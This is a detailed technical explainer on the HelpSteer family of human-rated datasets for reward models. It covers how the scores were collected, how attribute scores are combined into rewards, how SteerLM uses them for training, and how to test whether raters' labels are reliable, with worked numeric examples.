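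A developer who reuses these guidelines could split correctness into accuracy and completeness, mention repetition under only one attribute, and define complexity in terms of the reader throughout. Splitting a scale gives raters another score to enter for every response, so check boxes are less work if the developer mainly wants to know why a score is low.

### Collecting the scores

About 200 raters in the United States scored the HelpSteer responses. Candidates had to pass an English assessment, complete a training course and rate 35 sample responses as a test. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and one rater scored each response without comparing it with the others. At least two people then reviewed each set of scores. Roughly nine in ten rated responses, 37,120 in total, remained after filtering.

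Wang and colleagues preferred separate ratings partly because the work grows more slowly with the number of responses to a prompt. Rating n responses separately takes n ratings, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Four responses need six comparisons, and ten need 45.

This argument is based on comparing every possible pair, which developers rarely need. A rater can also settle all six comparisons among four responses by ranking them. If each rating consists of five scores, it takes longer than a comparison, and four responses require 20 scores. With only two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, raters make either two ratings or one comparison, so ratings lose their advantage.

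HelpSteer2 also required at least three raters for each response, and about 1,000 people took part. Each rater scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that this produced better calibrated scores, meaning that a much better response should get a much higher helpfulness score. It also made careless work less likely and easier to detect. They reduced the number of responses from four to two so that raters would have less to keep in mind.

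The collection method and the responses seem to matter more than the wording of the scales. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B model as a reward model on HelpSteer and, separately, on HelpSteer2, which has nearly identical anchors. It identified the better response in RewardBench 66.1% of the time when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. However, HelpSteer2 also had more raters per response, more varied prompts and responses from many models, so the result doesn't show how much the sequential ratings contributed.

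### Do five scores measure five things?

If two scales always receive the same score, the second one adds nothing. The correlations with helpfulness suggest that correctness comes close to this:

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution can be significant.

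By the same calculation, correctness explains 89% of the variance in helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all responses are coherent. There are also statistical reasons for the increase. HelpSteer2 combines three raters' scores, which removes some of the random error that weakens a correlation, and the scores for both attributes are more spread out, which tends to strengthen it.

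Verbosity and complexity correlate only weakly with helpfulness, so they clearly measure something else. The drop in verbosity's correlation from 0.26 to 0.06 suggests that HelpSteer2's raters rarely confused length with quality. This is a good reason for developers worried about long-winded responses to keep the verbosity scale.

Other rating studies found weaker correlations between overall quality and individual attributes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants' ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting a response was, 0.57 with how well it fitted the context and 0.50 with how natural it sounded. Lower correlations are to be expected in role-play, which has no equivalent of a wrong answer. Still, a correlation of 0.94 is high enough to question whether raters made two separate judgments.

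The correlation could come from a halo effect or from a real dependence between the two qualities. A halo effect is plausible because helpfulness comes first in the list of attributes, so raters who worked down the list would have formed an overall opinion before they considered the facts.

A developer could separate these explanations by having different people rate the two scales. If one rater's correctness scores still predict another rater's helpfulness scores almost as well, one person's halo can't be the cause. The test needs more than one rater per response, so it is possible with HelpSteer2, which had three, but not with HelpSteer, which had one. The test wouldn't detect a halo that all the raters share, such as one caused by neat formatting.

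Changing an irrelevant detail would help show whether it affects the ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rated business models. Adding that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the idea shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. A developer could do the same with human raters by showing them a polite and a brusque version of the same facts. If the polite version scores higher for correctness, raters are letting tone affect their judgment of the facts.

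### Do separate judgments add up to a preference?

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters' judgments of separate qualities predict which of two recordings they prefer overall. Native Japanese listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. They first chose the better version, then compared the two on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with a tie allowed on each.

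For each quality, the researchers subtracted the share of raters who chose B from the share who chose A, then added the five results. Suppose two of three raters prefer A's timing and the third calls it a tie, all three prefer B's emotion, and the other three qualities are tied. The sum is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, which predicts that most raters prefer B overall.

This sum predicted the majority's choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A model that learned separate weights for the five qualities did no better, at 92.1%. For Spanish recordings, on which raters agreed less, the sum matched the majority's choice in 82.6% of 293 comparisons.

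The result is less impressive than it looks because raters had already named a winner and may have adjusted their later answers to fit it. But 55% of their judgments about separate qualities were ties, so they didn't just repeat their verdict. Huo and colleagues also caution that the five qualities may not be a complete list and that the sum doesn't show what caused the overall preference.

Equal weights make sense here because, for each quality, raters said which recording was better. But HelpSteer's complexity and verbosity scales only describe a response, without measuring how good it is.

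### Training a model to predict the ratings

A reward model for HelpSteer2 has five outputs. Wang and colleagues took a language model and added a layer that converts its internal representation at the end of the response into five numbers, one per attribute. Training reduces the average squared difference between these predictions and the ratings:

loss = (1/5) × sum over the five attributes of (predicted score − rated score)²

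Take a response that is accurate but too long:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted score | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The loss is 1.34 / 5 = 0.27, and three quarters of it comes from verbosity, so the next update will mostly train the model to recognize excess length. When raters disagree about a response, predicting their average score minimizes the squared error, so scores of 4, 4 and 2 pull the prediction toward 3.3.

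Squared error also treats the scales as interval scales, so predicting 3 for a response rated 4 adds as much to the loss as predicting 0 for one rated 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity output helps the model distinguish length from quality, because it gives the model another place to record length. But this works only if the helpfulness ratings don't favor length, since the helpfulness output would also learn from any extra points raters gave to padded responses.

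### Turning five predictions into one reward

Most training methods need a single reward, which the developer can get by multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding the results. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this procedure for NVIDIA's largest reward model trained on HelpSteer2. NVIDIA published three sets of weights for its two main models:

| Model and use | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
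|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, general scoring | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, general scoring | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B, training language models | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The first set appears in *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, the documentation for the smaller model. NVIDIA recommends the second set for the larger model. Wang and colleagues used the third set to choose response pairs for DPO and to calculate the reward for PPO.

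The negative weight on verbosity means that, of two responses with otherwise equal scores, the shorter one gets the higher reward. A longer response can still get the higher reward if it scores well enough on other attributes. With the first set of weights, one extra point of helpfulness offsets about 1.6 extra points of verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness usually rise together, and one extra point on both offsets about 3.6 extra points of verbosity.

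An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. A user asks how to remove red wine from a cotton shirt. The short response lists three steps that work. The long one adds why they work and what to do if the stain has dried, so it gets a higher score for helpfulness but also for verbosity:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward, first set | Reward, third set |
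|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **7.65** | 6.95 |
| Long response | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7.50 | **7.60** |

With the first set of weights, the long response's total is 0.65 × 4 + 0.80 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 2 − 0.40 × 3 = 7.50, which is 0.15 lower than the short response's. With the third set, the long response's total is 0.65 higher, although the raters' scores are the same and NVIDIA used both sets with the same reward model.

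The two sets of weights for general scoring can also disagree. If the long response had a verbosity of 2, it would win by 0.25 with the smaller model's weights and lose by 0.03 with the larger model's. NVIDIA fitted each set to a particular model's predictions, so the sets are likely to differ somewhat, but a developer who copies weights from one model to another may reverse the result when two responses have close scores.

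The weight on complexity needs as much care as the one on verbosity. In the blue-light example, the two good summaries differ only in complexity, and the more complex one scores 0.55 higher with the first set of weights. Wang and colleagues included the attribute partly because people tend to trust experts. But readers may trust a response just because it sounds expert, and training with this reward encourages difficult words whether or not they help. Setting the weight to 0, as in the third set, removes that encouragement.

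### Who decides the trade-off

A rater making a binary choice decides whether extra detail is worth the extra length. With per-attribute ratings, raters score helpfulness and length separately, and whoever sets the weights decides how to trade one against the other. A rater who loves detail and a rater who hates it could give identical scores, and their preferences would then have no effect on the combined score.

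Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, so the weight on verbosity depended largely on which preferred and rejected responses the benchmark's creators had put together. If the preferred responses tend to be shorter than equally accurate rejected ones, the search will find a negative weight. The model's RewardBench accuracy is also somewhat optimistic, because they used the same pairs to choose the weights and to test the result.

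A developer building a particular product could instead collect a few hundred overall comparisons from its users and fit the weights to them. The separate weights for helpfulness and correctness would be unreliable, because the two scores are so similar that many combinations of weights fit almost equally well. NVIDIA's two weights for helpfulness, 0.65 and 0.30, may differ partly for this reason. The weight for verbosity should be easier to estimate, since that score varies more independently of the others.

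*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's attributes to define many different targets, rather than assuming a single correct set of weights. It then tests how well a language model can select responses to match each target. For example, a target might call for a correct but simple answer, which would suit a child better than a specialist.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

A model trained on ratings can also compare responses to different prompts. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have helpfulness ratings of 3 and 4, and two responses to a hard prompt have ratings of 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry model learns only the gap within each pair, so it could score both pairs −0.5 and 0.5. Those scores identify the better response to each prompt, but a developer who used them to pick the best two of the four as training examples would get the responses rated 4 and 1. A model trained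 with squared error learns to predict the ratings themselves, so its scores would select the responses rated 4 and 3.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this benefit with small reward models trained on HelpSteer. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses, and another learned only the differences. They then pooled the responses to all the test prompts and kept the 30% that each version scored highest. With the larger of two model sizes, the version that had learned the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher on the scale from 0 to 4. It ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%).

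The gain is modest but appeared in every repetition with both model sizes. It may not lead to a better language model, since models trained on data selected in two ways showed no difference in a preliminary comparison.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that about 26% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer lies between prompts, meaning that some prompts received better responses overall. In HelpSteer2, the figure is close to zero.

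Sequential rating may have contributed to this. A rater who has just scored a good response may give the next one a lower score than it would have received alone. That pushes the two scores apart and hides any difference between easy and hard prompts. But HelpSteer2 also always paired responses from two different sources, which would make them less alike than HelpSteer's responses, which all came from a single model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't separate the effect of the rating procedure from that of the responses or the raters.

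If sequential rating is the cause, HelpSteer2's scores are less comparable across prompts than Wang and colleagues claim. They argue that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. The ratings were still useful for selecting responses. In the same study, the larger model trained on HelpSteer2 with squared error selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model.

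NVIDIA later moved back toward a single score. Wang and colleagues found that training on helpfulness alone did slightly better on RewardBench than training on all five attributes. A successor, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, combines regression with Bradley-Terry training and gives each response one reward. NVIDIA's documentation warns that users can't compare these rewards between prompts. NVIDIA has marked its hosted version of the five-attribute model, *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, as deprecated and tells users to switch to another.

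### Putting the scores in the prompt

A developer can also train a language model on attribute scores without combining them into a reward. In attribute-conditioned training, the model learns to write responses that match requested scores. NVIDIA's version, SteerLM, has three main steps:

1. Train a model on the human ratings to predict attribute scores.
2. Use it to score the responses in a large set of example conversations.
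3. Train the language model on those conversations, with each response's scores included in the input.

NVIDIA writes the scores as a line of text such as "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:2". The language model trains on good and bad responses with their scores and learns what responses with given scores are usually like. When the model is in use, the developer or the user writes in the desired scores. In an optional fourth step, the model writes new responses for another round of training, but Wang and colleagues skipped it for HelpSteer because it brought little improvement.

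This gives the user some control over the trade-off that a weighted sum would fix in advance. In a test with HelpSteer, raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a much smaller effect, moving the reading level from US grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Someone still has to choose the default scores to request. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues requested a 4 on all five attributes, including complexity and verbosity, which makes the longest and most difficult response the ideal. With HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long, they got better results when they requested a 2 for complexity and verbosity.

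A requested score doesn't guarantee a matching response, because the basic method only imitates examples. *HelpSteer2* therefore introduces SteerLM 2.0, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to favor those that fit the request. The target follows from Bayes' rule:

P(response given prompt and scores) ∝ P(scores given prompt and response) × P(response given prompt)

The first factor on the right comes from the reward model, and the second from an ordinary language model that is not given the requested scores. Suppose the model writes three responses, and the reward model estimates their probabilities of having the requested scores as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the other terms are equal, the target shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, while the model currently gives each response 33%. Training makes the first response more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.27, and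 the third less likely, in proportion to 0.23, while the second hardly changes.

Wang and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.96, the original SteerLM scored 8.17, and SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 after two rounds. PPO scored 8.13 with the same reward model. The differences are small, and PPO and DPO each did best on other tests.

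In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text to which a language model assigned very low probability. The researchers had changed the procedure, so the result is weak evidence about the original, but it is a reason to check fluency as well as scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the basic idea as a baseline for newer ways to control language models, with a SteerLM-style model trained with attributes and their levels written before the question.

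### What happened when NVIDIA removed an attribute

Wang and colleagues tested in 2023 whether SteerLM needs all the HelpSteer attributes. They trained Llama 2 70B with every attribute and then again with one or more left out. TruthfulQA is a test of factual accuracy, and a higher value is better:

| Attributes in training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading level (US grade) | Characters per response |
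|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| Without helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| Without correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
| Without coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
| Without complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| Without verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |
| Without all five | 6.90 | 0.539 | 7.9 | 825 |

Removing correctness lowered the MT-Bench score more than removing any other single attribute, from 7.54 to 6.92, almost as much as removing all five. This is surprising if correctness and helpfulness measure nearly the same thing, because the remaining helpfulness scores should have made up for much of the loss. The small part of correctness that helpfulness doesn't cover may be valuable, or scores may have varied by a few tenths of a point between training runs.

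Wang and colleagues conclude that removing an attribute harms the quality it describes, which would mean that the model uses each score for its intended purpose. The table supports this for complexity and verbosity. Of all the single removals, removing complexity produced the simplest language and removing verbosity produced the shortest responses.

The evidence is weaker for correctness. Removing this attribute lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.014, but removing coherence, complexity or verbosity each lowered it more. The model trained without correctness also wrote responses with the highest reading level. Wang and colleagues see a risk here that models learn to sound sophisticated without being accurate.

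MT-Bench was also less reliable than it seemed. While preparing HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found errors in 13 of the 30 reference answers that the earlier GPT-4 grader used for coding, mathematics and reasoning questions. With a newer grader and corrected answers, the full SteerLM model's score dropped from 7.54 to 6.57. It still beat Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, which scored 6.01, but Wang and colleagues didn't regrade the versions with attributes removed.

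## Checking whether graded labels are reliable

A developer can test graded labels before training on them. Five checks cover the main ways in which such labels go wrong, and a dataset can pass one check and fail the next:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Do different raters give the same label? | Vague instructions, guessing or differences in taste |
| Are strong preferences easier to predict than weak ones? | Strength labels that raters chose arbitrarily |
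| Do raters give the same answer when asked again? | Opinions that aren't stable |
| Do raters and vendors use the scale alike? | Labels whose meaning depends on who gave them |
| Does the order of the responses matter? | Position bias |

### Agreement between raters

Agreement comes first because a developer only needs several people to judge the same responses. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues reported quadratic weighted kappa at three stages:

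| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

After the first figures came out low, the team clarified edge cases in the guidelines, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to judge helpfulness when a request is unclear. Raters who answer such questions differently will disagree even if they are careful.

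The team also removed labels, so the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 doesn't show how much the rating itself improved. The vendor dropped raters who often disagreed with others. If a sample's first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three scores that agreed most. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, so roughly a fifth must have needed the extra two. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of the labels.

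The last step, which removed the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, is easier to interpret. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which are closely related, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Filtering on helpfulness scores therefore mainly improved agreement on helpfulness and the attribute closely tied to it.

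Agreement on coherence started so low partly because nearly all the responses were coherent. Suppose two raters give 100 responses either a 3 or a 4. Each rater gives ten responses a 3, but only two responses get a 3 from both. Their scores match on 84 responses, but chance would produce 82 matches, so kappa is only 0.11. If both had used the two scores equally often, 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. A low kappa can mean that the responses hardly differ on that quality, in which case better training for raters won't help much.

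Developers can also learn little about individual raters from a single kappa for a large project. Cohen's kappa, which Wang and colleagues used, is designed for two raters. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000, few of whom rated many of the same samples, so its kappa describes the whole group. To find careless raters, a developer has to compare each rater's labels with other people's labels for the same responses.

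### What filtering does to kappa

Wang and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where those three labels were more than two points apart. Also removing pairs with an overall preference of 0 raised it to 0.878. They concluded that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement.

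These steps raise agreement by construction. Suppose five raters label a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first response. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 3, so the dataset records the pair as a unanimous preference for the second response, with an average strength of 2 ("better"). The labels from the two raters who preferred the first response are dropped. The average of all five labels is 0.6, which rounds to 1 ("slightly better").

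These filters can produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three raters ignore the responses and each picks one of the six labels at random, which gives a kappa of 0. Of the 216 combinations of three labels, 60 have a spread of two points or less. Keeping only those raises kappa to 0.83. Also removing the combinations that average to 0 after rounding raises it to 0.86, close to the 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference.

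NVIDIA's raters were clearly not guessing, since their raw kappa was 0.489 and the spread filter removed only 10% of their pairs, whereas it would remove 72% of pairs labelled at random. But the share removed is a useful sign of guessing only when there are few raters. With five raters, at least three labels always fall on the same side and so lie within two points of each other. The filter would therefore keep every pair, even if all five raters had guessed.

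Wang and colleagues also compare the final 0.878 with the 0.791 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and take the higher figure as a sign of good reliability. The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different scales and filters. The 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated from filtered labels.

Raters agree much less in unfiltered datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed all the original HelpSteer2 labels, including those NVIDIA had excluded. They turned the difference between a rater's two helpfulness scores into a preference and found a kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, whose raters compared the responses directly, kappa was 0.268.

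Someone judging a dataset should therefore ask for the kappa before filtering and the share of labels removed at each step. A developer can also test whether a filter helps by setting aside one random label per pair before filtering. If the filtered labels predict the reserved labels better than a plain average of all the other labels does, the filter has removed noise. The comparison should use the same pairs for both, because dropping the hard pairs would make any method look better.

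### Does the strength label carry information?

If raters picked strength labels arbitrarily, a reward model would predict their choices equally well at every strength. Llama 2's helpfulness model, as described earlier, was instead much more accurate on strong preferences than on weak ones. Meta also tested its safety model, and tested each model on the other's pairs:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
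|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The decline also appeared when Meta tested a model on pairs collected for the other purpose. The safety model predicted helpfulness choices poorly, but it still did better on strong preferences than on weak ones. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a model having specialized in one set of guidelines. Meta also found that raters agreed more often when the responses were clearly different.

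On pairs with the weakest label, the models do little better than guessing. A developer who sees this should consider giving those pairs less weight, or dropping them as Meta later did for Llama 3.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

A developer can also test strength labels without a reward model, by asking whether a strong preference from some raters predicts what another rater will choose. Khorasani and colleagues did this with HelpSteer3. For every pair with at least three labels, they set one rater's label aside and kept the case only if all the others preferred the same response. They averaged the others' strengths and checked whether the remaining rater had chosen the same side:

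| Average strength of the other raters | Labels set aside | Same side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

NVIDIA's earlier filtering guarantees the 100% figure, so it is not strong evidence that strength predicts agreement. According to NVIDIA, the published dataset contains labels from up to three raters per pair. Wang and colleagues had already removed pairs on which the three labels were more than two points apart.

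If two raters choose 1 and 2, a third rater who disagrees has to choose −1 or lower. The ratings then span at least three points, which excludes the pair from the dataset. The only combinations that can contain a disagreement are therefore 1, 1 and −1, or the same with the signs reversed. The two raters who agree then have an average strength of exactly 1, so disagreements can occur only in the lowest of the three groups.

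The published counts fit this explanation exactly. In the lowest group, 96.35% agreement on 3,236 labels means 118 disagreements, each from a pair on which the three raters split two to one. Such a pair contributes one case to the audit, because setting aside either majority label leaves two raters who disagree. A unanimous pair contributes three cases. The audit used 2,467 pairs, so 2,349 were unanimous, and the total is 118 + 3 × 2,349 = 7,165 cases, the number Khorasani and colleagues report.

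Random labels would produce a similar table. If three raters guessed and the developer applied the same filter, the audit would find 90% agreement in the lowest group and 100% in the other two. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their 100% applies only where the other raters already agree, but they still conclude that the audit supports the relevance of strength labels. Their significance tests don't support that conclusion, because they assume that strength and agreement could have been unrelated, and the filter guarantees that they are related.

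In unfiltered data, even strong preferences sometimes conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs had raters who strongly preferred opposite responses. The researchers have released the individual labels for both datasets, so a developer could repeat the audit on data that still contains the disagreements.

### Do raters repeat their own answers?

Two people may disagree because each has a firm but different opinion, or because neither has a stable opinion at all. Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish the two. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants couldn't see their earlier answers:

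| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong and slight preferences differ in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish the difference. The 15-point gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even ignoring that each person gave several answers. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some who didn't repeat their choice may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response.

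Low repeatability limits how accurately any model can predict participants' answers. Suppose ties don't occur and a participant has a settled preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. Two answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the rate in this study. A model that predicted every participant's settled preference correctly would still match only 80% of their answers. If a developer's reward model reaches 75% on such data, most of the remaining errors may come from the labels.

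Other raters have been more consistent over shorter periods. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts compare pairs of Chinese paintings and repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least ten other pairs in between. Each expert gave the same answer for between 78.3% and 93.3% of the repeated pairs. Experts may be more consistent judges, but some could also have remembered their first answers.

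Zhao and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which an expert prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Depending on the expert, between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples were inconsistent in this way. Choosing at random without ties would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. This check doesn't require repeated questions, but it requires at least three responses to the same prompt, which most preference datasets don't have.

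Developers can also include pairs with a known answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. The study included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of the 48 ratings of those pairs were the maximum. It also repeated some ordinary pairs after a long delay, with the order reversed. On a forced preference scale, raters should always give identical responses the weakest label, so a rater who marks one "much better" isn't reading them.

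### Differences in how raters use the scale

Raters can agree about which responses are good and still use the numbers differently. In the painting study, experts also scored each painting from 1 to 5. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts judged three categories of painting, so differences between the paintings may explain part of this variation. But the differences were large even though Zhao and colleagues had shown the experts reference paintings for the score levels beforehand and kept these available throughout.

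Suppose the strictest of these experts gives one painting a 3 and the most generous gives another a 4. The 3 is 0.70 above the strict expert's average, while the 4 is only 0.35 above the generous expert's, so the 3 may be higher praise. A developer can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. The correction works only if raters received comparable responses. Otherwise, a rater who got bad responses would look strict, and the correction would raise scores that were already right.

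Strength labels should instead be divided by the rater's typical strength, which adjusts the size of each preference but keeps its direction. Subtracting the rater's average could turn a slight preference for one response into a preference for the other.

Whole teams of raters can differ in the same way. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and their labels form two peaks, near "better" in each direction. A different company, Translated, supplied the raters for multilingual prompts, and their labels cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, since they came from ShareGPT, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations, so the responses may have differed less.

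Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, but those labels have a single peak around no preference, like Translated's. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their labels have two peaks. The guidelines and the models that wrote the responses also changed between the two datasets, so several causes may have combined. To measure the vendor's effect, a developer would have to give the same few hundred pairs to both vendors.

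If the difference does come from the vendors, a reward model that uses strength labels as margins would learn larger gaps for English prompts than for multilingual ones, even where the responses differ equally in quality. Learned cut-points could correct this, but only if each vendor had its own set.

Kappa also depends on how spread out the labels are. It is 0.857 for the multilingual subset and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the others. Translated's multilingual labels are less spread out, so the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more, and the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that its raters were less consistent. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that raters disagreed by about the same amount in the multilingual and general subsets.

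### Position bias

Raters may favor a response because of where or when they see it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This difference is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reason may instead be that stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

The older helpfulness scores show almost the same imbalance. The second response had the higher score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. The second responses may really have been better, but HelpSteer2's raters also scored the two responses one after the other, so the same bias could have affected both sets of labels.

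For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues looked at the average preference instead, which would be 0 if neither position had an advantage. The average is −0.003 overall and leans slightly toward the first response for coding (−0.128). A value near 0 is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because raters who favor the first response can cancel out others who favor the second.

The imbalance is much larger in MultiPref, where labels favor response B over response A by 1.78 to 1 (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*). In the painting study, every expert chose the painting labeled A in more than half of the comparisons, and one chose it in 70% of them. Neither imbalance proves that position affected the raters, since the better items may have appeared more often in one position.

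Showing the same pair in both orders separates these explanations. If a response wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its win rate averaged over both orders is about 55%, and coming first adds about 5 points. If several people judge each pair anyway, the developer can show each order to half of them without collecting more judgments. Jha tested three language models as judges with both orders, and they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the order changed.

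Random ordering stops a rater's bias from consistently favoring one model or one kind of response. The bias remains, but it acts as noise, which more labels can average out.

### Error or taste?

When raters disagree, the source of the disagreement matters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources into the data (such as an ambiguous prompt), the task (such as a confusing interface) and the raters (such as their personal preferences or mistakes). It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

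Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters preferred opposite responses, leaving out those with only slight preferences or ties. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then assigned causes to a sample of them. A pair could have several causes, of which these were among the most common:

| What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
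| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from mistakes by raters. The evidence supports this only partly. They worked with 100 examples from each dataset, then checked their categories on 50 more, where they agreed moderately about the causes (kappa just under 0.6). The categories also describe how the responses differ, which doesn't show whether a rater was wrong. If the guidelines call for short answers and a rater rewards a long one, the disagreement is about length even though the rater made an error.

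Jha asked whether the choice of raters changes the labels. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

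Chance errors could produce a figure close to the 9.2% even if experts and crowdworkers value the same things, because both raters in a group of two can be wrong. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that ties don't occur, and that every expert and crowdworker independently gets it wrong 18% of the time. The two groups would then choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group is unanimous.

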